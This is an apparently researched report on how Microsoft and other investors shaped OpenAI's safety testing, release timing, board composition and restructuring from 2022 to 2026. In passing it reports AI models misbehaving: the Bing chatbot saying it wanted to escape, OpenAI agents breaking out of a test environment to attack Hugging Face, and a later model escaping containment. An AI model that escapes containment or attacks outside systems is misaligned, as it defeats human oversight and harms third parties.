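Microsoft unveiled the new Bing in the United States in February 2023. The company would not say which OpenAI model Bing used, only that the model was more advanced than the GPT-3.5 model behind ChatGPT, according to Stratechery's *New Bing, and an Interview with Kevin Scott and Sam Altman*. Microsoft later confirmed that the chatbot ran partly on GPT-4.

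Within days, users reported insults and false statements. Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at The New York Times, was "deeply unsettled" by a two-hour conversation with the chatbot, Mollman (2023) reported. The chatbot called itself Sydney, told Roose it loved him and said it wanted to escape the search engine, according to Fortune (2023). Microsoft soon limited each conversation to five turns.

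In June 2023, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had urged Microsoft to move slowly in adding GPT-4 to Bing, because reducing the inaccurate and strange answers might take time. Microsoft went ahead anyway, according to Warren's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about Bing’s bizarre AI responses*. Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat’s unhinged responses* relays the same report, so it adds no independent support.

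The Journal also described a rivalry that might explain Microsoft's hurry. OpenAI had given Microsoft only a few weeks' notice before releasing ChatGPT to the public, as Microsoft was starting to build OpenAI's models into Bing. Microsoft executives were reportedly anxious about the launch. The launch therefore contributed to the competitive pressure that OpenAI was asking Microsoft to resist.

OpenAI was holding back its own release of GPT-4 at the time. In the safety report that accompanied the model, OpenAI said it spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements before launching GPT-4 in March 2023, partly because it feared that a race between developers would lower safety standards. The reported India test in November and the Bing launch about five weeks before GPT-4's release both fell within those six months.

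Microsoft therefore brought GPT-4 into public use sooner, and it did not need to persuade OpenAI to change its own schedule. But OpenAI did not publicly oppose the Bing launch, and Altman appeared at Microsoft's offices on 7 February to discuss the product. If Shaw is right that the earlier board had approved GPT-4 by then, Microsoft disregarded OpenAI's advice but followed the joint process.

Microsoft defended its preparation and its decision to test with the public. Its October 2023 paper describes extensive testing of the model with OpenAI, several more rounds on the chatbot, and a gradual release so that Microsoft could fix problems before more people had access. Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, had told Axios, "You can't build the perfect product in a lab", according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative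 Artificial Intelligence*.

This argument has some merit. Real users try things that testers don't, and the five-turn limit was a quick response to what they found. But gradual release makes a product safer only if the company reads the complaints before it expands access, and users in India had reported the same kind of hostility months earlier.

### Disputed approvals inside OpenAI

OpenAI's leadership was also accused of misrepresenting the joint board's decisions. In the winter of 2022, Altman told OpenAI's directors that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that the joint board had approved only one, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an excerpt from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey.

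A second dispute concerned GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of the model. Altman reportedly wrote that OpenAI's legal team had said GPT-4 Turbo did not need the joint board's review. OpenAI's lead counsel contradicted him, according to Windows Central's summary of the Journal's reporting. The evidence includes a screenshot purportedly from the Slack messages of Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer.

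At the trial, Musk's lawyer asked Schizer to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it needed none. Schizer said no board should accept that, even if the model turned out to be safe. He was giving an opinion about how a nonprofit board should behave, so his answer is not evidence that Altman did what the lawyer alleged.

None of these accounts includes a claim that Microsoft asked Altman to skip a review or misstate its result. If the accusations are true, the joint board was weak mostly for reasons other than investor pressure, and OpenAI was poorly placed to insist that Microsoft respect the board.

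### Bypassing a process without rewriting it

Most of the ways a backer might influence safety policy require the developer's cooperation. To release GPT-4 in India, Microsoft needed only a copy of the model and a product to put it in. There may be no record of Microsoft pressing OpenAI because it may not have needed OpenAI to decide anything.

This makes the cause easier to establish than usual. If Microsoft released GPT-4 before a required review, its own decision caused the breach, regardless of what OpenAI's executives were thinking. It still has to be proven that the rules required approval and that Microsoft did not have it, though Campbell's testimony and the earlier accounts make this likely. Microsoft's denial is weaker if, as Madhyamam reports, the company has withdrawn its claim that the test did not use GPT-4. The board's rules from 2022 and its records of the test would be much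 better evidence, but neither is public.

There is no comparable evidence that Microsoft got a safety policy rewritten. OpenAI had not yet published a safety framework, and in October 2023 Microsoft still described OpenAI's equivalent policy as "in-progress". None of the accounts describes Microsoft asking to change the joint board's thresholds or remove its power to review models.

A weakened rule applies to every later model until someone restores it. Skipping a review affects only one release, but it can still do lasting damage if nobody objects, because staff learn that they can ignore the rule. This is why Kokotajlo's claim that the board did nothing afterwards matters, though Shaw's account suggests Microsoft did get approval for the next release.

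The existing process apparently already required a review, so stricter wording would not have solved this problem. OpenAI could have protected the process better by withholding the model from Microsoft until the review was complete, if its contract allowed that.

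## Microsoft and other investors in the OpenAI board crisis of November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman as chief executive. By the following Tuesday night it had agreed to take him back, and most of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving. Microsoft had no vote on the board, but its offer to hire OpenAI's staff helped reverse the decision. Its executives then advised Altman on who should join the new board, which would oversee both him and the company's work on safety.

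### The dismissal

The board had six members. Altman, Greg Brockman (OpenAI's president) and Ilya Sutskever (its chief scientist) worked for the company, while Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo did not. Sutskever had written a report on Altman at the request of other directors. It accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of creating an environment "not conducive to the development of safe artificial general intelligence", according to Piedmont Exedra (2026). Sutskever and the three outside directors voted 4–0 to dismiss Altman.

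McCauley later testified that she had believed OpenAI was "structured to resist pressure from investors", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). None of the six directors held a financial stake in the company, and no investor had a seat (Jones, 2023, *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing, Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance*). Microsoft's 2019 and 2021 contracts gave it the right to appoint a director, but it never used this right and the 2023 contract left it out, according to *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), a decision by the UK's competition regulator, the CMA.

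Toner testified that the directors took no input from Microsoft, other investors or customers before dismissing Altman (Field and Lopatto, 2026). Microsoft had less than an hour's notice of the public announcement. Nadella told the court that a director should have called him first because Microsoft was OpenAI's "largest investor and strategic partner", according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI 'amateur city' in Musk-Altman feud*.

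### The offer to hire OpenAI's staff

OpenAI employees began threatening to resign before Microsoft had offered them anything. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote to colleagues that weekend that a "whole horde" of OpenAI staff had told Altman and Brockman they would leave.

On Saturday morning Nadella texted Altman, "I have one idea." At 8:25 that evening, about 32 hours after Altman's dismissal, Nadella sent him a message from Brad Smith, Microsoft's president. Microsoft had prepared the papers for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc. (short for Responsible Artificial Intelligence), and could file them as soon as the state office opened on Monday. Smith wrote that Microsoft could then "support Sam in whatever way is needed", according to court documents that GeekWire reviewed.

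In a deposition, Nadella confirmed that Microsoft had estimated that absorbing the team would cost roughly $25 billion. This would have matched employees' pay and replaced their unvested OpenAI shares. *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* (Atkins, 2026) reports that he acknowledged an offer of up to $29 billion at the trial. Either sum is about twice what Microsoft had invested in OpenAI.

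On Sunday, OpenAI's board named Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, as interim chief executive instead of reinstating Altman. Just before midnight, Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft to run a new AI lab. Fortune (2023) reported that by Monday nearly all of OpenAI's more than 700 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman. On Tuesday morning, Scott publicly confirmed that Microsoft would hire any OpenAI employee who wanted to join.

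Hundreds of people cannot easily leave a company together, because they all need new jobs at once, they may lose valuable shares, and AI researchers also need a great deal of computing power. Microsoft could provide the jobs and computing power and make up for any lost shares. Luciano-Adams reported that, according to Toner's testimony, Microsoft's involvement "significantly increased the credibility of employees' threats" and gave Altman more leverage to demand his job back.

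Toner also said the offer "changed the calculus" for the directors as they weighed how best to serve the nonprofit's mission. She did not explain how in the reported testimony, but the reasoning is fairly easy to reconstruct. Without the offer, the board might have lost some staff but kept control of a working AI developer under a new chief executive. The offer meant that those staff could keep building powerful models inside Microsoft, where the nonprofit had no authority over them, so holding firm might have left the board overseeing very little.

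Sutskever had voted to dismiss Altman but then voted to reinstate him. He testified that he feared the instability would destroy OpenAI and called his reversal "a Hail Mary".

Nadella said he mainly wanted to keep the team from starting a new company or joining a competitor. He denied ever demanding Altman's reinstatement. McCauley remembered a conversation in which Nadella "wanted to restore things to as they had been", according to Slashdot's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Testifies In OpenAI Trial*, which relays CNBC's coverage. Both accounts could be true if Nadella made his preference clear without presenting it as a condition.

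Bloomberg's *OpenAI Investors, Led by Thrive, Angle to Bring Back Altman* reported, citing unnamed people, that Microsoft would accept Altman's return to OpenAI if the board resigned and the company changed its governance to prevent another such upheaval. Nadella publicly confirmed part of this that Monday, saying that Microsoft "would definitely want some governance changes".

### The venture investors and the employee share sale

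Thrive Capital, a venture firm, was OpenAI's largest investor after Microsoft. It was about to lead a purchase of up to $1 billion of OpenAI stock from employees and other shareholders at an $86 billion valuation. Thrive had not yet wired the money, and it made clear to OpenAI that Altman's departure would affect what it did next, according to a syndicated report on NDTV.

If employees had sold all $1 billion of stock, they would have received about $1.4 million each on average. *OpenAI's $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* (Clark, Holmes and Victor) reported that the sale was in doubt after Altman's dismissal. *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns* (Heeter and Clark) reported that it was back on track once he returned. The staff therefore had a financial reason to want him back, whatever they thought of him or the board. The directors held no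 shares, so they had no money of their own at stake.

Khosla Ventures and Tiger Global, also venture firms, joined the campaign to reinstate Altman. The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Investors Try to Get Sam Altman Back as CEO* described Microsoft and Thrive as helping to orchestrate it. Altman had told investors that he wanted a new board and governance structure if he returned, so Microsoft's reported conditions matched his own.

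Some investors considered suing the directors. Vinod Khosla, the founder of Khosla Ventures, predicted "a multi-month legal battle" if D'Angelo refused to back down. A lawsuit was a weak threat compared with the prospect of losing the staff within days.

Fortune (2023) reported that by Sunday, talks between the board and the executives and investors seeking Altman's return had stalled over the board's membership and role. The directors had by then faced two days of pressure, but they agreed to reinstate him only after Nadella's announcement and the employees' letter. This order of events fits Toner's account, but the announcement and the letter came too close together to tell from the timing how much each mattered.

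### How far Microsoft caused the reinstatement

The best independent evidence comes from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which investigated whether Microsoft had gained control of OpenAI. It reviewed internal documents from both companies, including material that Musk's lawyers had not selected to support his case. The published decision leaves out many confidential details.

The CMA concluded that Microsoft was "an influential actor, rather than a driver of these events". Microsoft had little direct contact with the directors after the dismissal and dealt mostly with Altman and other OpenAI executives. Staff and executives at OpenAI organised the letter themselves. But the CMA found that OpenAI might not have reinstated Altman without Microsoft's active support.

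Toner explained in her testimony why she changed her mind, which the documents could not easily show. She was describing events from two and a half years earlier, and a director who gave way has some reason to emphasise outside pressure, but her account agrees with the CMA's and with the order of events. Microsoft's offer was probably one cause of the board's retreat, along with the staff's loyalty and financial interests.

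The directors had discussed other ways to resolve the crisis, including a merger with Anthropic in which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, might run OpenAI. Toner called this "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options". A merger would have been worth much less to Anthropic if most of OpenAI's researchers had already gone to Microsoft.

### The text messages about new directors

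On Tuesday 21 November, while negotiating his return, Altman exchanged texts with Nadella and Scott about who should join the board, and Smith joined the conversation later. A transcript became public in January 2026 with the names of most candidates blacked out. When Altman asked whether one person would be acceptable, Nadella replied "No". Scott gave one candidate a "strong no", then wrote "Strong strong no". Readers could not tell whether Microsoft had objected to a safety specialist, a critic of the company or someone else.

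An unredacted version came out in May 2026, during Nadella's testimony. GeekWire reported that the person Scott had emphatically rejected was Diane Greene, who had run Google's cloud business. Nadella had also objected to Bing Gordon, a venture investor who had spent 14 years on Amazon's board. According to GeekWire, Nadella testified that he opposed both because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors in AI.

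The table gives some of the people they discussed.

| Candidate | Background | Response from Microsoft's executives | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diane Greene | Former head of Google Cloud | Scott and Nadella objected | Did not join |
| Bing Gordon | Former Amazon director | Scott suggested him; Nadella objected | Did not join |
| Belinda Johnson | Former Airbnb executive | Scott called her "great" | Did not join |
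| Ursula Burns | Former head of Xerox | Nadella suggested her | Did not join |
| Anne Sweeney | Former Disney television executive | Smith suggested her | Did not join |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Former head of the Gates Foundation | Nadella suggested her | Joined in March 2024 |
| Larry Summers | Former US Treasury secretary | Smith called him "too risky" | Joined in November 2023 |

Nadella's reason for rejecting Greene and Gordon makes commercial sense, because a director with links to Google or Amazon might have learned Microsoft's plans or steered OpenAI towards another cloud company. But the board's duty was to OpenAI's mission, and a director who was inconvenient for Microsoft might have served it well.

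Microsoft was less successful at getting its own candidates appointed. Of the 14 people it proposed, only Desmond-Hellmann ever joined the board, according to Lopatto (2026). Altman proposed an initial board of Summers, D'Angelo and Bret Taylor, a software executive. When Smith objected that Summers was too "mercurial", Altman replied that he would accept Summers to save the company, and asked, "can you guys live with it?" Nadella asked for Summers's phone number, and Summers joined the board.

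Nadella testified that Altman and other OpenAI insiders had started these discussions and that the board could have ignored his suggestions. Taylor testified that the outgoing board had formally appointed the new one. The CMA also found that Microsoft's role in choosing the directors was "not decisive".

The texts show Altman seeking Microsoft's consent and dropping the two people Nadella opposed, Greene and Gordon, though the directors might have turned them down anyway. They also show Altman helping to choose the people who would supervise him. They don't support the much stronger claim that Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff made to reporters, that Microsoft was "essentially choosing the board members of the nonprofit".

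### Business experience and safety experience

Musk's lawyer asked Nadella why none of the people he suggested as directors had a background in safety. Nadella replied that most of them were business leaders, and added, "I didn't think the challenge was safety." He thought OpenAI needed directors mature enough to make sure the company didn't "blow up".

An email that Scott sent during the crisis suggests that Microsoft already saw the dispute in much the same way. He told colleagues that Sutskever and Altman had been "increasingly at odds" about several matters (Internal Tech Emails, 2026, *The fate of civilization is at stake*). But Nadella also testified that he never got a specific explanation for the dismissal. He had therefore ruled out safety as the problem without knowing the directors' reasons, and Sutskever had told the directors in his report that Altman's conduct was bad for safety.

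The new board had less experience of AI safety and governance, at least at first. McCauley and Toner, who worked on AI policy at Georgetown University, left, and Sutskever lost his seat. Taylor had made his career in software and Summers in economic policy. The board regained some of this expertise in August 2024, when Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, joined. He now chairs its safety committee.

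Microsoft therefore helped to remove directors who had acted partly on safety concerns, and it recommended replacements chosen for other qualities. The evidence that Microsoft influenced who oversaw safety at OpenAI is strong. None of the texts, testimony or regulatory findings describes Microsoft asking OpenAI to drop a test, raise a risk threshold or release a model sooner in return for its support.

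Later events at OpenAI do not fill that gap. The company disbanded its Superalignment Team, which studied how to keep very powerful AI under control, shortly after Sutskever left in May 2024. The new board may have been less inclined than the old one to protect the team, but the team had also just lost a leading advocate. Nobody at the trial is reported to have said that Microsoft asked OpenAI to close it. The jury sided with Altman, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026), and Musk said he would appeal.

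### The observer seat

During the crisis Nadella had complained that "surprises are bad". In December 2023 Microsoft gained the right to appoint an observer to OpenAI's nonprofit board. The observer could attend meetings but not vote, so Microsoft might hear that the directors were worried about a model or an executive before they acted. Published accounts do not describe what the observer heard or said about safety.

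Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board in July 2024. Axios' *Microsoft gives up observer seat on OpenAI board* reports that Microsoft told OpenAI in a letter that it had seen "significant progress" from the new board and no longer needed the role. Microsoft wrote that it had "accepted" the role, whereas Axios reported that it had pushed for it. Microsoft may also have left because of competition regulators, since the CMA had opened its investigation the month Microsoft gained the seat.

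Apple had also been due to get an observer seat, but OpenAI decided to have no observers. It said it would find a new way to inform partners such as Microsoft and Apple, and investors such as Thrive and Khosla. The CMA found that Microsoft was already in regular contact with OpenAI's senior managers, so Microsoft probably lost little information by leaving.

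## How fundraising and revenue targets affect release speed and safety testing

Investors' demand for revenue growth can leave a developer with less time for safety testing, even if they never mention testing. OpenAI had an operating loss of $12.3 billion on revenue of $6.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026). It therefore needs investors' money to keep operating. Investors often want to see sales growing before they invest, which gives the company a revenue target. To meet that target, it may need to release a new model by a certain date. Much of the safety testing has to wait until the model is nearly finished, so if training overruns and the release date does not move, the testers have less time.

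Suppose a developer plans six weeks of training and six weeks of testing before a launch it has promised to investors. If training takes ten weeks, only two remain for testing. The executives can then postpone the launch, test less, or relax the rule that called for six weeks of tests, and they may face this choice even if the investors never mentioned safety.

Evidence that an investor set a revenue target is not enough to show that a company did less safety testing. The company could have met the target by hiring salespeople or raising prices, or missed it and explained why. It could also have automated its tests so that they took less time.

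### The $100 million target of 2022

The best evidence of an investor's revenue target comes from Mira Murati, OpenAI's vice president of applied AI and partnerships in 2022. According to her notes from the time, people at the company cited $100 million in revenue more often than any other goal that year. Altman had told employees that Nadella and Scott said OpenAI needed to reach this figure to justify Microsoft's next investment of up to $10 billion. In her deposition, Murati said Altman had described the target as important for keeping Microsoft's money coming, GeekWire reported. Microsoft was already preparing that investment in April 2022, according to GeekWire's coverage of Nadella's testimony.

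This is strong evidence that Altman told his staff about a condition from Microsoft, but weaker evidence that Microsoft set one. Murati heard about it from Altman, and a chief executive who wants more sales may find it useful to cite an outside demand. GeekWire quotes no message from Nadella or Scott about the target.

OpenAI responded by expanding its sales and marketing team and its business with corporate customers, so the target probably did change how OpenAI ran its business. But nothing in Murati's reported notes or testimony connects the target to shorter safety testing or an earlier release.

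OpenAI does not seem to have put the target ahead of caution with GPT-4. It spent six months on safety work before releasing the model, including part of 2022, when selling a better model might have helped it reach the $100 million target.

ChatGPT did come out before the end of the year, on 30 November, and OpenAI's directors learned of it from Twitter. McCauley called it "extremely concerning" that a major release could happen without the board's knowledge. But ChatGPT had no paid version for its first two months, and Altman described it as a "research preview" of existing technology, so it seems unlikely that OpenAI released it to meet a revenue target. By the time Microsoft signed the $10 billion deal in January 2023, ChatGPT's popularity had given Microsoft a much better reason to invest.

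### Nadella's texts about charging for ChatGPT

In mid-January 2023, shortly before the deal, Nadella texted Altman to ask when OpenAI would start charging for ChatGPT. Altman said he hoped to be ready by the end of the month but could be flexible, and asked whether Nadella had a preference. "Overall getting this in place sooner is best," Nadella replied, in part. Two weeks later he asked how many subscribers OpenAI had. Altman answered that legal issues had delayed the launch. The subscription went on sale on 1 February for $20 a month.

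GeekWire describes this as Microsoft pushing OpenAI to make money from ChatGPT's success. Nadella wanted OpenAI to charge soon and said so while Microsoft was still negotiating its investment. But OpenAI had already planned the subscription and had its own reason to hurry, because its computers could handle only 6 million users a day and it had turned away 50 million people who tried to sign up. Despite Nadella's preference, OpenAI also waited to charge until it had dealt with the legal issues.

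Even if Nadella had brought the date forward, the effect on safety would have been small, because people were already using the chatbot. The exchange matters more as evidence that Altman invited his largest investor to comment on the timing of a launch. He could have done the same for a launch that still needed safety tests.

### Shorter testing periods in 2024 and 2025

The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed safety tests of GPT-4o, a model that works with speech and images as well as text, into about a week to meet a launch date in May. Employees told the newspaper they had felt pressured to hurry. OpenAI acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff but denied cutting corners. It unveiled the model the day before Google's annual developer conference, so competition with Google may explain the date better than pressure from investors.

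OpenAI's leaders may also have wanted to move quickly for their own reasons. Windows Central reported that Jan Leike, who led the company's work on making AI systems behave as intended, left in 2024 after disagreeing with its leaders over safety strategy.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside testers only days to assess its latest models. Eight people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that the tests were also less thorough and had fewer resources, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that some testers had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4, and that one current tester called the change "reckless".

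Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, replied that the company balanced speed and thoroughness well, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025). The comparison with GPT-4 may exaggerate the cut in testing time, because those six months also included safety research and improvements to the model. A small update to an existing model may also need less testing than a new one. But eight people close to the work told a newspaper about the change, and they complained about the quality of the testing as well as the time allowed for it.

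These accounts attribute the shorter tests to competition and demand for the models, not to investors. City AM names Google, Meta and xAI as the rivals OpenAI was trying to stay ahead of. Pressure from competitors is hard to separate from pressure from investors, since an executive who fears falling behind Google may also fear for the next funding round. That year OpenAI was counting on money from SoftBank that was conditional on its restructuring. Investor pressure is therefore a plausible cause of the shorter tests, but nobody has described an investor asking for them or setting a deadline that made them necessary.

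### The Preparedness Framework's competitor clause

Within a week of the Financial Times report, OpenAI revised its safety framework. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. The revised framework also says OpenAI may adjust its own requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

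As conditions for using the clause, OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risks had really changed, announce any adjustment publicly, and check that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards stricter than the rival's.

A reasonable argument for this is that if a careless company has already made a dangerous capability freely available, a cautious company that withholds it may lose customers and research funding without making anyone much safer. The argument is weaker when the second release would add to the danger, for example by reaching many more people. OpenAI would also be deciding for itself whether the argument applies while it was losing sales to the rival.

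Investor pressure does not trigger the clause. But once a rival had given OpenAI grounds to relax a requirement, an investor could more easily ask for a faster launch, and OpenAI could agree without breaking its framework. The clause could serve investors in this way, but that is not evidence that an investor asked for the clause.

OpenAI has also faced complaints that it did not follow the rules it retained. Its framework requires safeguards against deceptive or unpredictable behaviour when staff make heavy use of a model rated "High" risk for internal research. Fortune (2026) reported in July that some experts doubted whether OpenAI had put these safeguards in place properly, and that others had made a similar complaint in February. Fortune did not attribute the alleged lapses to investors.

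### The training pause of August 2026

In July, OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it would slow the release of another model, Astra, because of its hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that this may have been the first time a frontier developer committed to slowing one of its own models over such a risk, and notes that in February Anthropic had rolled back its own promise to pause.

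OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. Separately, the company was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs. Reports that OpenAI paused a large training run are right in substance, but they combine these two decisions.

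OpenAI made these decisions when its investors had reason to want it to move faster. The day after the announcement, 刘 relayed a report that some shareholders were disappointed by OpenAI's sales. Its revenue had grown by 18% from the first quarter to the second, but was far below Anthropic's second-quarter revenue of more than $11.5 billion. OpenAI still chose to delay its own research, so pressure for growth does not always determine its decisions.

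But the pause had little effect on near-term sales. Fortune (2026) reported that work on products for customers continued, and Altman said the delay would affect later models more than the next one. By early September, OpenAI had begun releasing Astra, the first model it had rated a "critical" cybersecurity risk (Fortune, 2026). Some online commentators suspected that OpenAI was using safety to explain a disappointing training run. Outsiders cannot easily rule this out, but the July attack gave OpenAI an obvious reason to stop and check.

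### The September 2026 statements on pace

Within nine hours on 12 September 2026, leaders of four frontier developers endorsed slower AI development. Dario Amodei first published an essay arguing that companies must improve their models more slowly. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, agreeing on common safety standards and limits on progress among democracies, and seeking a wider agreement with authoritarian governments, according to *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026). Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, who co-founded and chairs Google DeepMind, also agreed, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

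Anthropic was then preparing to go public and seeking a $2 trillion valuation, according to Randall (2026) in *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization*. Altman said OpenAI would not list in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. He also said OpenAI was under no pressure to list, according to 证券时报's *突传利空，事关AI* (2026). The same article notes that The New York Times had already reported OpenAI was considering a delay until 2027, so safety may not have been the deciding reason.

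Altman's explanation suggests he expected public shareholders to make caution harder. CNBC journalist Deirdre Bosa made a similar point about quarterly reports and a share price that moves every second. According to 张 in *三巨头支持“放缓”、OpenAI推迟IPO*, she said the companies' valuations and promised returns depend on moving fast.

Investors' reactions were mixed. On the next trading day, 14 September, Nvidia fell by more than 3% in the morning, and AMD and Intel by 5% to 6%. But Alphabet rose by almost 2%, Microsoft by 1.6% and Meta by about 1.4%, according to Roytburg's *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here* (2026). Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026) reported that the S&P 500 closed down 0.48%. Investors were also worried about rising oil prices and interest rates that day, so the overall fall does not measure their opinion of a slowdown.

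Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, said that Nvidia depends on its customers' spending, while Microsoft and Google could stop building data centres and profit from the ones they have. If he is right, a slowdown would hurt some of OpenAI's and Anthropic's backers and leave others with more cash, at least for a while. Investors therefore may not all want the fastest possible release.

Assets linked to OpenAI and Anthropic themselves also fell after the statements, by 7% and 2.8% respectively on the cryptocurrency exchange Hyperliquid, Securities Times reported. OpenAI's larger fall probably reflects the delayed listing as well as fears of slower progress.

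The statements did not commit anyone to a halt. "Until they say that, they're not actually slowing down," Luria told Roytburg. David Sacks, an investor and adviser to President Trump, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He said that if they didn't, their appeal was a bid to shape regulation in their favour.

OpenAI paused some training again in late September, after another model escaped containment (TechSpot, *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*, 2026). Its representatives told reporters they had discussed a pause with Anthropic and Google (ABC News, *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety*, 2026). Anthropic reportedly kept to its schedule for an autumn listing after Amodei's essay (Xinhua). OpenAI's September pause is better evidence of a change in conduct than the statements, but it followed a specific incident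 and does not show that the company had slowed down in general.

Safety warnings can also help a company raise money. ABC News reported that the companies were presenting themselves as cautious market leaders just when they needed fresh capital. Anthropic replied that it had called for regulation for years, and OpenAI pointed to its recent training pause. 张 relays a more cynical view, that it is easier to tell investors a company is slowing down for safety than that it is running short of money. If that is right, financial pressure would slow development instead of speeding it up.

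### Whether money buys time for safety work

OpenAI estimates that the monitoring system it adopted as a precaution in August adds about 20% to the cost of the computing it covers, and it will not bill customers for this, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. OpenAI loses money, so its investors are in effect paying for the monitoring. A developer with only a few months of cash left might have had to choose between monitoring its models and training the next one.

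The timing of payments may matter as much as the amount, because an investor has less leverage once it has paid. In 2022 Microsoft had not yet committed the $10 billion, so OpenAI had good reason to care about a $100 million target. The August 2026 pause came five months after OpenAI announced a $122 billion round. Investors still have leverage if the developer will soon need more money, and OpenAI probably will. It expects to spend about $750 billion on computing by 2030, according to a New York Times report cited by 证券时报. Abundant capital can therefore fund a delay while still committing the company to faster growth later.

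Investors also have reasons to fear accidents, since a serious one could bring lawsuits, new laws and lost customers. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025), who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, argues that markets discipline companies fairly well when a product harms its buyers, but less well when a catastrophe harms outsiders.

A company cannot pay for damage beyond its assets, and its shareholders can normally lose only what they invested. A disaster that did $5 trillion of harm would cost the owners of a $1 trillion company at most $1 trillion. Trout adds that racing for market share distorts research spending, and that one major accident would damage the whole industry's reputation. The company taking the risk would bear only part of that damage. An investor such as Amazon or Nvidia, with stakes in several developers, would bear more of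 it and so has a stronger reason to want all of them to be careful.

Trout expects market discipline to be weak when an accident harms an outside company, as the attack on Hugging Face did. OpenAI still slowed down, citing the attack, Astra's hacking abilities and the speed of its own research. It did not mention a request from any investor.

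## OpenAI's 2025 restructuring and the safety conditions set by state attorneys general

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit arm, which had capped investors' returns since 2019, into a public benefit corporation (PBC) with ordinary shares. Investors had made billions of dollars in funding conditional on such a change. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could have challenged it in court. In return for not objecting, they obtained written commitments about who makes safety decisions at OpenAI and what those people may consider.

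### What investors wanted

Under the old structure, investors could lose their entire investment if OpenAI failed, but their profits were capped if it succeeded. Fortune (2024) reported that the cap and the unusual structure may have led some potential investors to decline. In a December post about its plans, OpenAI (2024) said that investors wanted to back it but needed "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness".

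By then some investors had already written this demand into a contract. In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a $157 billion valuation. The investors received notes that would convert into just over 4% of the company's shares if OpenAI met certain conditions within two years, according to heise online's *OpenAI receives fresh money from Microsoft, Nvidia & Co*.

Press accounts differ slightly on the penalty for missing the deadline. The Peak, a Canadian newsletter, cites a New York Times report that the money would turn into debt unless OpenAI became a for-profit business. ITPro's *OpenAI just raised $6.6bn in funding, but it drove a hard bargain* cites Reuters as reporting that some of the investors could renegotiate or take back their funds. heise online adds that they could ask for more shares. These accounts are compatible, since a lender that can demand repayment can use that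 right to bargain. If the investors had forced OpenAI to accept half the valuation, for example, their $6.6 billion would have bought about 8.4% of the company instead of 4.2%.

These terms preserved the investors' leverage over OpenAI after they had paid, because the company was spending the money to cover its losses and would have struggled to repay it.

SoftBank's 2025 investment added an earlier deadline, because the round it led depended on OpenAI converting by the end of that year. When the restructuring closed in October 2025, OpenAI gained access to the full sums that SoftBank, Thrive and other venture firms had promised, according to *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains* (Nolan, 2025). OpenAI also needed Microsoft's consent, and Nolan describes the talks between them as the main obstacle.

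The evidence that investors caused OpenAI to restructure is strong. They controlled money it needed and asked for ordinary shares, and OpenAI gave their demand as a reason for the change. None of the reported terms mentions safety tests, release decisions or the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), but the plan OpenAI drew up to satisfy investors would have changed who oversaw all of these.

### From the first plan to the final deal

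Under OpenAI's December 2024 plan, the public benefit corporation (PBC) would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business", while the nonprofit would hire its own staff and do charitable work in health care, education and science. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), written by a former OpenAI employee and lawyers and advocates from two nonprofit groups, points out that this would have left the nonprofit with no more power over the business than any minority shareholder.

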